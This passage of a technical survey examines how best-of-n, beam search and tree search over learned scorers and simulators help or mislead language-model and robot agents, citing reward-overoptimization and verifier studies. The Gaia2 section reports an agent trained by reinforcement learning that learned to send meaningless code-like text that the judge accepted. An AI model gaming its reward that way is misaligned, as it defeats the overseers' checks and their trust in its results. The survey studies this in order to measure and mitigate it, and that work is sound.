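A plausible mechanism is that a simulator that predicts a single board relies on one prediction of what the opponents will do. An attack may then rank first because that prediction leaves its target undefended. The more candidates the agent considers, the more likely it is to find an attack that benefits from such a prediction.

The web and tool experiments don't include such a test. An online shop's pages change mainly in response to the agent's own clicks, which should make them easier to predict than a Diplomacy board. An agent that bids in auctions or trades in markets is closer to the Diplomacy case, because its result depends on decisions other people haven't made yet.

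## Does best-of-n get worse as it draws more candidates?

Best-of-n can get worse as it draws more candidates, but in published tests on coding agents, success has levelled off rather than fallen. The clearest declines appeared in experiments on maths solutions and written responses, which drew hundreds or thousands of candidates per question. The tests on coding agents drew far fewer, usually under thirty.

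Choosing among finished attempts removes one source of error, because no simulator has to predict their results. It also makes exploitation easier to detect. Adding candidates to a pool can never lower its highest predicted value, so researchers need to track only the true value of the chosen candidate.

### A maths verifier that peaked at 400 solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues reported an early example of best-of-n getting worse with more candidates in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They built their system from GPT-3 models in three steps.

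1. Fine-tune one model, the generator, on about 7,500 school maths problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each problem and label a solution correct if its final answer is right.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels.

For each new problem, the system drew 100 solutions and returned the highest-scoring one. With 6 billion parameters in each of its models, it slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

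Cobbe and colleagues then varied the number of solutions without changing either model. The share of problems solved rose as the number of solutions increased to 400, then began to fall. They suggest that the risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly eventually outweighs the benefit of a larger search.

A likely cause of the decline is that the verifier relied on superficial features. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it did, because even a verifier much smaller than the generator worked well. Bad labels can't explain the decline, because a solution with flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right final answer counts as correct in both training and the test.

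Results improved when several top-ranked solutions voted on the final answer. With 100 solutions, the best number of voters was three to five, and with 3,200 it was about thirty. One overrated solution can't win such a vote alone. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, such as a number or which model of disk is in the basket, so it is harder to apply to code, where two correct programs rarely look alike.

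### A stand-in for human judgement

Most written responses have no answer key, and human ratings of thousands of candidates are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. They then used best-of-n to select responses by proxy score and treated the gold score as the responses' true value.

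Let d be the square root of the divergence between best-of-n and the policy, which is roughly log n − 1 for large n. The gold score, measured from the policy's average, followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here α sets the initial gain, and β sets the loss that eventually overtakes it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and its predictions held when they then tested it with up to 60,000.

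The formula implies a slow decline, because d grows only with the square root of log n. If the gold score peaks at 400 candidates, the response selected from 60,000 would still keep 83% of the peak gain, and the gain would not disappear until about 1.3 billion. Under this curve, drawing too many candidates wastes computing time long before it eliminates the benefit of selection. But the curve averages over many prompts, so individual tasks can decline much faster, as in the worked example where success fell to 8% at 256 attempts.

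Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their scores remained more reliable under selection. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the two had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

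Independent Gaussian errors in the proxy's scores would slow the gain without reversing it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving quality. Their explanation is an interpretation of the curve, since they didn't measure how unusual the selected responses were.

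The gold model makes the experiment affordable, but it is also a learned model. A response counts as good even if the gold model scores it too highly, so the experiment can't detect errors that the gold and proxy models share. Such errors are plausible because both are GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues name the difference between the labels and what people actually want as their main limitation. With human judges, the decline could therefore start earlier than it does in the gold scores.

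In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies from a different model family. They drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n. This peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%.

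They also prove a limit for a simplified setting in which true rewards are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The average gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the divergence and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, further search cannot raise the limit. Since K is about log n − 1, the largest useful n grows roughly in proportion to the amount of preference data. The limit describes a plateau and doesn't predict a decline. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M fitted the measured peaks almost as well as growth with √(log M), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

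### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that language models wrote for short coding tasks. A model kept writing solutions until one passed the task's unit tests, which ran the code on a few inputs and checked the outputs. The researchers then ran a much larger set of tests on the accepted solution and called it a false positive if it failed. One false positive was a function that was meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into integers. It passed the unit tests because their inputs contained only integers.

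With an accept-or-reject verifier, success on any one task levels off at the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which is Iyengar's ceiling. Weaker models produced more false positives, so their ceilings were lower. Some had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, so they couldn't match it with any number of attempts.

Drawing more candidates doesn't lower the success rate under this rule, but it can lower the net benefit if a wrong answer is worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each false positive, and counted 0 if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

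The benefit falls with more attempts because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and each attempt at them is correct with probability 0.8 and otherwise rejected. On the hard half, each attempt is correct with probability 0.01 and wrongly accepted with probability 0.03. The agent submits the first accepted attempt, or nothing if none is accepted.

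| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Wrong submissions | Average payoff at a cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 1.5% | 0.345 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 2.9% | 0.372 |
| 10 | 54.2% | 12.6% | 0.039 |
| 100 | 62.3% | 36.9% | −0.852 |

The success rate keeps rising with more attempts, but the payoff peaks at two. Benchmarks that score a wrong answer the same as no answer would show only the rising success rate. An agent that buys disks needs to be measured by payoff, because returning a wrong disk costs more than reporting that it found none.

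The limit of five attempts is specific to these tasks and that cost. False positives increased steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference. People wrote the tests in this study. Tests written by a language model may reject correct solutions as well as accept incorrect ones.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

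Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, tested best-of-n with errors they had introduced themselves. They ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on 60 tasks from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark. In these tasks, a simulated robot arm must handle objects while obeying safety rules, such as not touching a person's hand.

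At each decision, the model proposes up to 75 candidate movements, each lasting five control steps. A physics simulator called MuJoCo predicts the result of each one, and a fixed rule computes

score = 0.5 · safety + 0.5 · progress.

Safety is 0 if the simulator predicts no violation and drops towards −1 as predicted violations add up. Progress rewards steps such as reaching for the right object, grasping it and carrying it to its target. The robot executes the movement with the highest score and then chooses again.

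Neither the simulator nor the scoring rule is learned. The simulator and the tasks both run in MuJoCo, so the predictions would be exact without added errors. The researchers introduced one of three errors at a time. The first added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the predicted coordinates of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands by changing properties such as motor strength, friction and object mass. These errors affected only the scores, because the robot carried out its chosen movement under the original physics. The researchers then scored that movement again without the error to get its true value over the five steps.

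The table gives the results over all 60 tasks. Safe completion means that the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

| Simulator used for selection | Candidates | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Exact | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

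On average, selection with a faulty simulator was no worse than taking a single candidate. Its main drawback was that it barely reduced violations on average, whereas the exact simulator more than halved them. With the exact simulator, safe completion had already reached about 50% at five candidates, so a larger search could add little.

Some tasks do show the pattern expected from exploitation, in which drawing more candidates raises scores but worsens actual results. In a frying-pan task with noisy positions, the average score of the chosen movement rose from 0.119 at five candidates to 0.196 at 75, while its true value fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never finished this task, but it always did when it used the exact simulator to choose movements. In the easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 increased the average score from 0.182 to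 0.202, but safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

The largest group-wide decline that persisted in extra runs was on the hardest human-safety tasks, with a robot arm that responded too strongly. Safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. When Khattar and colleagues included more runs, it fell from 77% to 64%. With the exact simulator, it stayed above 80%. The average predicted score also fell, so this isn't a clear case of exploitation. A larger pool can't lower the highest score in a given state, but the average could still fall because the robot reached different states in each run.

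Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results. The benchmark has four sets of tasks at three levels of difficulty, and testing each with three errors gives 36 combinations. The steepest decline among 36 curves probably overstates the true effect, for the same reason that the highest of many scores is too high.

Their evidence about unsafe choices is more systematic. They counted how often the robot chose a movement that the simulator predicted to be safe but that broke a rule in reality. As the number of candidates grew, this count rose from 17 to 50 with the arm that responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 with the arm that responded too strongly, while the number of decisions stayed nearly the same.

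For noisy positions, the researchers reused saved decisions and considered only candidates that the simulator predicted to be safe. Choosing the one with the most predicted progress led to 95 unsafe movements when they used the first five candidates and 161 when they used 75. Part of this increase may come from 268 harder decisions that they counted at 75 candidates but left out at five, because none of the first five looked safe.

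A stricter safety filter that uses the same predictions can't catch these movements, because they already look safe. Selecting less sharply and refitting the score weights each helped with only some of the errors.

The deliberate errors make the cause clear, but they may not resemble the errors of a learned model. According to Khattar and colleagues, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found a similar problem with rewards learned from human preferences. Planning with those rewards reduced a robot's true return by up to 76%, and best-of-n could do worse than a single action.

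### Coding agents that choose among finished attempts

Coding agents usually draw far fewer candidates, because each one is a long series of edits and commands. *LatentSift* (2026) defines two success rates that show how well the verifier chooses from a pool of attempts. The selected rate is the share of tasks that the chosen attempt solves. The oracle rate is the share of tasks that at least one attempt in the pool solves, which is what a perfect judge would achieve. Adding attempts to the pools can't lower the oracle rate, so a decline in the selected rate must come from the verifier's choices.

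In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier to estimate whether an attempt had succeeded. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects. Using the verifier to choose among 16 attempts raised the success rate to 32.0%, from 20.6% with a single attempt. Each doubling of the number of attempts added roughly the same amount, with no sign of a decline.

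*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger agent and compared two kinds of verifier. One runs tests that another agent wrote for the task. The other is a language model that reads the whole attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and estimates the probability that the attempt is correct.

| Verifier | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 34.4% |
| Tests alone, or the reader alone | Up to 26 | Levels off at 42–43% |
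| Both combined | 16 | 49.4% |
| Both combined | 26 | 51.0% |
| Oracle | 26 | 64.4% |

Perfect selection among the 26 attempts would have raised the score by 30 points. Either verifier alone raised it by about 8, and the two combined raised it by 16.6. The tests often failed to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. The verifier that reads the attempts separated them better, but the agent's explanations or writing style could distort its ratings. Combining the two helps because a wrong solution with a good explanation may still fail the tests, and a wrong solution that passes the tests may still get a low rating from the other verifier.

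The levelling off at 42–43% means the verifiers often chose wrong attempts over correct ones. This may be the mild form of exploitation, in which the winner's score keeps rising while its true value stalls. But if many wrong solutions passed the tests, the same plateau would appear even if the agent picked at random among the top-scoring attempts, as Iyengar's ceiling implies. The curve alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

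Twenty-six attempts may also be too few to reveal a decline. Best-of-n can make an attempt at most n times as likely to be submitted, so an error that occurs in one attempt in 10,000 can affect at most 0.26% of submissions at n = 26, but up to 4% at n = 400, where the maths verifier peaked. Jain and colleagues list one system, SWE-RL, that drew 500 candidates and solved 41.0% of the tasks, but a single result can't show whether fewer candidates would have been better.

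*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) takes a similar approach to agents that operate a desktop computer. Its judge compares short accounts of what happened in each attempt instead of the full recordings. The paper's best score came from ten attempts per task, five by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5. Using two models can make the attempts more varied, but it complicates any comparison with five attempts by one model, because both n and the source of the candidates change.

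*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) showed how much the choice of verifier matters when the candidates stay the same. Its verifier, Scout, has only 4 billion parameters and was trained on annotated failures. The table compares Scout with two general-purpose models that chose from the same attempts, and with single attempts by a strong agent.

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
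|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Selection by Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Selection by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Selection by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, selection by Gemini 3.0 Flash did slightly worse than a single attempt by Opus 4.6. This doesn't show that selection hurt, since the pool's own single-attempt success rate may have been lower than Opus's. The comparison holds the pool fixed, so it measures the verifier's quality, not the effect of drawing more attempts.

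*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) varied the number of attempts from one to ten on 14 tasks. Each judge accepted or rejected the attempts, and the test then picked one of the accepted attempts at random. The success rate was 22.9% with one attempt, and more attempts helped only when the judge could tell successes from plausible failures. With this selection rule, a weak judge should normally make the success rate level off rather than collapse as attempts increase.

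All these systems wait until the attempts are complete, so the verifier can't stop the agent from making an early mistake in every attempt. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) instead scores each action before the agent executes it, and uses the first proposal's score to decide whether to generate alternatives. The agent then selects many times within one attempt, and an overrated action can affect every later step.

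### A judge that failed during training

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete verifier failure, but it arose during training, not through best-of-n. Gaia2 tests agents on tasks in simulated smartphone apps, such as finding information in messages or updating a calendar. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference solution. Fixed details, such as an email's identifier, must match exactly, while a language-model judge assesses free text.

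The researchers used an early version of this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the agent to earn higher rewards. On search tasks, where the agent only has to send the user an answer, it learned to send complicated code-like text that contained no useful answer but that the judge mistakenly accepted. The researchers then added a second check, on the style of the message, to every task. In follow-up experiments, this check stopped the behaviour and prevented further exploitation.

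Reinforcement learning can make such messages common even if the original agent would almost never have written one, because each rewarded message makes similar ones more likely. Best-of-n leaves the agent unchanged and can choose only from messages the agent already produces. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy than best-of-n did.

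A verifier's accuracy on ordinary attempts can't rule out such a failure. In a set of 450 human-labelled attempts, 99% of those the Gaia2 verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language-model judge alone. These figures are useful for predicting how best-of-n will perform with similar agents and few attempts. They are much less useful for an agent trained against the verifier, because its attempts may no longer resemble the labelled ones.

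## Does a learned scorer mislead tree search and beam search?

A learned scorer can mislead both tree search and beam search, because both use it to judge unfinished attempts, which are harder to judge than finished ones. On maths problems, searches that select at every step often do no better than best-of-n with the same scorer. In tests on web agents, tree search did better than choosing among finished attempts, and it succeeded most often at the largest budget tested.

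### Selecting at every step

In best-of-n, a scorer's error can affect only the final choice, because a correct attempt stays in the pool until then, however badly it ranks. Beam search uses the scorer much earlier. If the click on "Electronics" gets too low a score, the beam drops it and every purchase that would have followed. If a useless page gets too high a score, the next candidates come from that page. Tree search keeps low-scored pages in its queue and can return to them if enough of the budget remains.

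Selecting at every step can also change an agent's behaviour far more than best-of-n does. Suppose an agent draws two candidates at each of ten steps and keeps the one with the higher score. This takes about as many policy calls as best-of-two over whole attempts, which can at most double an attempt's probability. With stepwise selection, the probability can double at each of the ten steps, so a sequence that always scores highest can become up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. This can favour a good plan that the policy rarely produces or a bad plan that the scorer overrates at every step.

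Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how the risk grows with the number of steps. They call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the right answer. If the search loses its last viable path with probability δ at each of T steps, it still has one at the end with probability

(1 − δ)ᵀ.

With δ = 0.05, this is 0.60 after ten steps and 0.21 after thirty. A wider beam lowers δ, because a beam of width w drops every viable path only when at least w nonviable paths score higher than all the viable ones.

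An agent that doesn't search can also make a mistake at each step, so these figures need a comparison. Suppose each action from the policy keeps the agent on track with probability 0.8, and it can't recover from a mistake. The table compares methods for a ten-step task. All except the single attempt use the same number of policy calls.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 11% |
| Best of four attempts, with a perfect judge | 37% |
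| Best of four actions at each step, right 85% of the time | 20% |
| Best of four actions at each step, right 90% of the time | 35% |
| Best of four actions at each step, right 95% of the time | 60% |

In this example, step-by-step selection has to be right slightly more than 90% of the time to beat best-of-four with a perfect judge. Small improvements in the scorer beyond that point make a large difference.

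Returning to earlier steps can help with some scoring errors. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the example of a value function that reacts one step late. It can't help choose the current step, but it indicates whether the previous one was a mistake. Only a search that can go back can use this information. The paper presents an algorithm that sometimes erases steps at random, guided by the value function, and proves that for a broad class of scoring errors its accuracy doesn't decline as the text gets longer.

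### Best-first search on real web pages

Koh and colleagues' 2024 tree search was an early test of search with a learned scorer on realistic websites. It acts on real pages, so only the scorer is learned. The search repeatedly scores the most promising page in its queue and adds that page's successors, until a score passes a threshold or the budget runs out. GPT-4o scores each page based on the instruction and the screenshots so far, using the same scale as WebDreamer's scorer, from 1 ("complete") to 0 (failing), and the search averages 20 of its answers. The search also samples 20 suggestions from the policy and tries the five most common actions.

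Each new page enters the queue with the score of the page it came from, so one overrated page can put as many as five of its successors ahead of better pages.

Koh and colleagues varied the budget and the scorer on 200 VisualWebArena tasks.

| Pages scored per search | Scorer | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 24.5% |
| 5 | GPT-4o, 20 answers | 32.0% |
| 20 | GPT-4o, 1 answer | 28.5% |
| 20 | GPT-4o, 5 answers | 32.5% |
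| 20 | GPT-4o, 20 answers | 37.0% |
| 20 | LLaVA (a smaller open model), 20 answers | 30.0% |
| 20 | True reward | 43.5% |

Success rose with the search budget, so the smaller searches were missing good pages. Search with the true reward solved 13 more tasks than search with the best learned scorer, which shows that scoring errors caused failures even though more search still helped. Scoring errors may account for more than those 13 failures, because the true reward recognises only completed tasks, while a perfect value function could also guide the search towards promising pages.

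Averaging helps because, with only one answer, a mistaken "complete" gives a page the highest possible score and ends the search. With 20 answers, most of them have to be wrong in the same way for that to happen. Averaging can't remove an error that GPT-4o makes every time, such as misreading the "from $19" listing.

Koh and colleagues also used the same scorer for best-of-n selection among finished attempts. Success levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Tree search with a budget of five pages reached 32.0%, using roughly as much compute as five attempts. This lead was only about four tasks, but it grew to 14 with a budget of 20 pages.

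*EXACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared best-first search with Monte Carlo tree search, using GPT-4o as both policy and scorer. Monte Carlo tree search did better on VisualWebArena's classifieds tasks (37.6% against 33.8%) and Reddit tasks (23.8% against 21.9%), but slightly worse on shopping (29.4% against 30.3%). Like Seer, it executes the most-visited action, which should limit the effect of one inflated score. It also used about 1.7 times as many tokens, which may explain some of its lead.

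They then added a store of lessons from earlier tasks and a debate step, which gives the scorer arguments for and against each page before it assigns a score. The debate raised success by 1.6 percentage points on average. Success rose from 19.9% to 23.6% on hard tasks, where the debate helped most, but fell from 50.7% to 49.3% on easy ones. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, the agent solved 19.4% with search and 11.2% without it.

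Success on the classifieds tasks also rose as the search examined more pages, up to 15 per tree. But this test doesn't isolate the effect of search. The stored lessons go into the prompts of both the policy and the scorer, so a larger search can improve both by producing better lessons.

Most of the remaining errors came from GPT-4o misunderstanding pages or images. In one example, it assumed that the cheapest product on a page sorted by date was the cheapest on the whole site. An agent buying a disk could easily make this mistake, and a scorer that uses the same model might approve the purchase.

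### Beam search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that beam search outperforms repeated sampling when there are few solutions but falls behind as the number grows. They tested beam search with a value function and with a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step. Beam search drew eight candidates per step for each finished solution, so it used much more compute than repeated sampling.

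The table shows beam search's lead over repeated sampling in percentage points of coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. The problems come from the MATH benchmark, where level 5 is the hardest, and DeepSeekMath 7B generated the solutions.

| Problems | Value function, 1 solution | Value function, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
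|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with none in the training data | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, the researchers looked at problems that beam search failed to solve with the value function. In 77% to 89% of these failures, the search had generated at least one path that could lead to the right answer, then dropped every such path. The researchers completed each path 4 or 16 times and counted it as one that could lead to the right answer if any completion was correct. A path with a one-in-sixteen chance of success could meet this test, so some of the dropped paths were unlikely to succeed.

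Coverage exaggerates the problem for most agents. If one of 32 attempts buys the right disk, coverage counts the task as solved, but the agent still has to identify that attempt, and without an oracle it can't turn the full advantage of repeated sampling into correct purchases. Beam search was ahead in every row when only a single solution was generated, where coverage is the same as ordinary accuracy. Coverage is the right measure when a reliable checker exists, as in computer-checked proofs.

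A second experiment comes closer to testing for exploitation. Yu, Li and Wang kept eight paths at each step but increased the number of candidates the scorer chose them from. Coverage didn't improve, and in some cases it fell. The larger search may have found more errors in the scorer. But coverage also depends on variety, and the top eight of many candidates may be more alike than the top eight of a few, so coverage can fall even if the average path gets better.

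The same caution applies to their finding that choosing almost at random can help. On both sets of unfamiliar problems, this kept a good path 11.2 percentage points more often than taking the highest scores did.

### When only one answer counts

Beam search and best-of-n differ less in tests that require one final answer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the two methods on 23 sets of maths problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a process reward model.

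| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of 8 solutions is correct | 79.8% |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search weren't significantly worse than best-of-8, but they generated far more text. The scores were least reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-8 used only the last step's score, so it avoided the least reliable scores.

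Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 did not improve results. Cinquin and colleagues point out that either the policy never produced higher-scoring steps or the scorer couldn't recognise good steps. The first row shows that the policy often produced correct solutions that the scorer failed to select.

Greedy best-first search did far worse than picking the best candidate at each step, although both used the same scores. A likely reason is that best-first search compares partial solutions of different lengths. If scores tend to fall as a solution gets longer, the search keeps returning to short ones. Giving priority to longer solutions raised accuracy only to 48.1%, so the difference in lengths may not fully explain the result. The web agent of Koh and colleagues also compares states at different depths, but it searches no more than five actions ahead.

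Joo and Klabjan compared beam search and best-of-n at two budgets, on four benchmarks with two generators. With 16 parallel solutions, best-of-n was ahead in six of the eight comparisons. With 64, it was ahead in only three, and beam search improved in all eight. This is the opposite of the trend in coverage, probably because best-of-n can't identify many of the extra correct solutions it draws. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so individual results are uncertain.

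They also tested a different rule for choosing which paths to keep. Similar paths tend to share scoring errors, so a beam can fill up with versions of the same mistake, such as three routes to the "from $19" listing. Their rule keeps the set of paths with the highest value of

Σᵢ sᵢ − B √(Σᵢ Σⱼ kᵢⱼ).

Here sᵢ is a path's score, kᵢⱼ is the similarity of two paths from 0 to 1, and B reflects how large the errors may be. The penalty is B · m for m identical paths but only B√m for m unrelated ones. With 64 parallel solutions on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the rule raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.8% for one generator and from 66.4% to 70.2% for the other. The scorer stayed the same, so ordinary beam search wasn't making the best use of its scores.

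### Wider beams with a poor scorer and a better one

Dalal and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a wider beam depends on the scorer. They ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including maths, medicine and logic. The first scorer favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text that a model finds probable. The second was a process reward model. The table gives success rates in percent.

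| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Widening the beam lowered Llama's result by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9 when perplexity was the scorer, but raised the three models' results by between 3.4 and 8.9 points when the process reward model was used instead. Assuming the runs are independent samples, the losses are 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors and the gains are about 2, so the evidence that a good scorer helps is stronger than the evidence that perplexity does harm.

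If the losses are real, a plausible explanation is that perplexity favours predictable text, including vague or repetitive steps. Independent random errors can't explain the losses.

Dalal and colleagues traced one failure in a biology question, where the search chose a path with the wrong answer because it scored slightly higher (−3.0405) than a path with the right answer (−3.0496). They also examined 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly without search but wrongly with a search of width 4. The wrong answers had consistently higher scores. This is weak evidence of exploitation, because a wider search is designed to find higher-scoring paths, whether they are right or wrong.

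The process reward model gave its best results at width 4, the largest width tested, where one subject with one random seed took about a week on a high-end GPU. The experiment shows that a better scorer can make modest widening worthwhile, but not at what width further widening starts to worsen results. It also doesn't test the numerical limit that Dalal and colleagues derived, because it didn't measure the quality gap or the scorer noise that the formula requires.

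### How accurate must the scorer be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, controlled the scorer's accuracy. A language model wrote database queries and short programs for maths problems. A simulated scorer checked each one against the correct result to get a score s between 0 and 1, then returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

Tree search did worse than best-of-n when τ was 0.8 or lower, but its success rose sharply at 0.9, where it began to do better. The search may have been especially sensitive to false high scores because it completed each partial program several times and kept the highest score. If a partial program has five wrong completions, each with a true score of 0, the chance that at least one gets a score of 1 is 67% at τ = 0.8 and 41% at τ = 0.9.

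Chen and colleagues concluded that a scorer needs at least 90% accuracy before tree search clearly helps. This threshold is specific to their search method and to random errors, whereas real scorers can make the same mistake repeatedly. It also doesn't mean that the scorer ranks 90% of pairs correctly. When true scores are 0 or 1, a scorer with τ = 0.9 ranks a correct program above a wrong one only 81% of the time, gives both the same score 18% of the time, and ranks the wrong one higher 1% of the time.

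With real scorers, tree search did not significantly outperform best-of-n. The success rates with the best scorer tested for database queries, which also received the results of running them, were as follows.

| Scorer | Benchmark | Best-of-n | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Spider | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Learned | Bird | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| Oracle | Spider | 71.0% | 76.2% |
| Oracle | Bird | 27.0% | 29.3% |

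Chen and colleagues examined 28 Spider questions that best-of-n answered correctly but tree search didn't. In 17, the scorer preferred a wrong program to a correct one. In the other 11, the search stopped before finding a correct program. When a wrong partial program got a high score, the search usually kept extending it instead of trying others. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods.

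### Coding and research agents

Unlike the web agent of Koh and colleagues, some agents can't return to an earlier state. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) studies coding agents that can't save and restore their environment. It trains separate language models to estimate the value of each action. If these models overrate an action, the agent can change the project's files before it discovers the mistake, and may then have to repair the damage or start a new attempt.

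*KARL* (2026) combines step-by-step selection with repeated attempts in an agent that searches for information and answers questions. At each step, a value function with 4 billion parameters chooses between two candidates. The system repeats the whole search N times, then selects a final answer by best-of-N or a weighted vote. It uses extra compute to increase N and keeps the number of candidates per step at two. If the value function rejects a good step in one search, it can still choose that step in another, but repeating the search helps much less if it underrates the step every time.

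## Do short horizons, ensembles and pessimism help language-model agents?

Short horizons, ensembles and pessimism can help language-model agents, but less reliably than in control tasks. A short horizon limits how much error builds up in the simulator but doesn't reduce the scorer's errors. An ensemble reveals an error only when its members disagree, and repeated samples from one language model often share the same mistake. Pessimism has the strongest guarantees, but it can make an agent reject good options.

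### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced model-based policy optimization, or MBPO, which trains a policy on short simulated sequences that branch off from real experience. MBPO picks a real state s₀ that the agent has visited, then repeats two steps k times:

aₜ ~ π(sₜ), sₜ₊₁ ~ p̂(sₜ, aₜ).

Here π is the current policy and p̂ is the simulator. The policy then trains on a mixture of real and simulated steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, there are often 5 to 20 simulated steps for each real one once the simulator is good enough. Even k = 1 gave a pronounced benefit.

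Short sequences are safer because the simulation lemma's bound grows roughly with the square of sequence length. But they don't rule out exploitation, and *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) notes that MBPO's policy can still over-exploit the simulator. One wrong prediction may be enough, since an agent that misreads the "from $19" listing makes its mistake on the next page. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore estimates where the simulator is reliable and adapts the simulated sequences to those regions.

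WebDreamer's one-step lookahead resembles MBPO with k = 1, because every simulation starts from a real page. But MBPO trains its policy on short sequences from all stages of a task, so the policy can learn how early actions affect later rewards. WebDreamer's scorer has no such training, and must estimate from one predicted page whether a whole task, such as a purchase, is on track. With a shorter horizon, the simulator has fewer steps to predict, but the scorer has to judge the outcome from less of the task. That tradeoff seemed worthwhile for WebDreamer, which did better with one simulated step than with two or three.

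### Letting the agent choose how far to look

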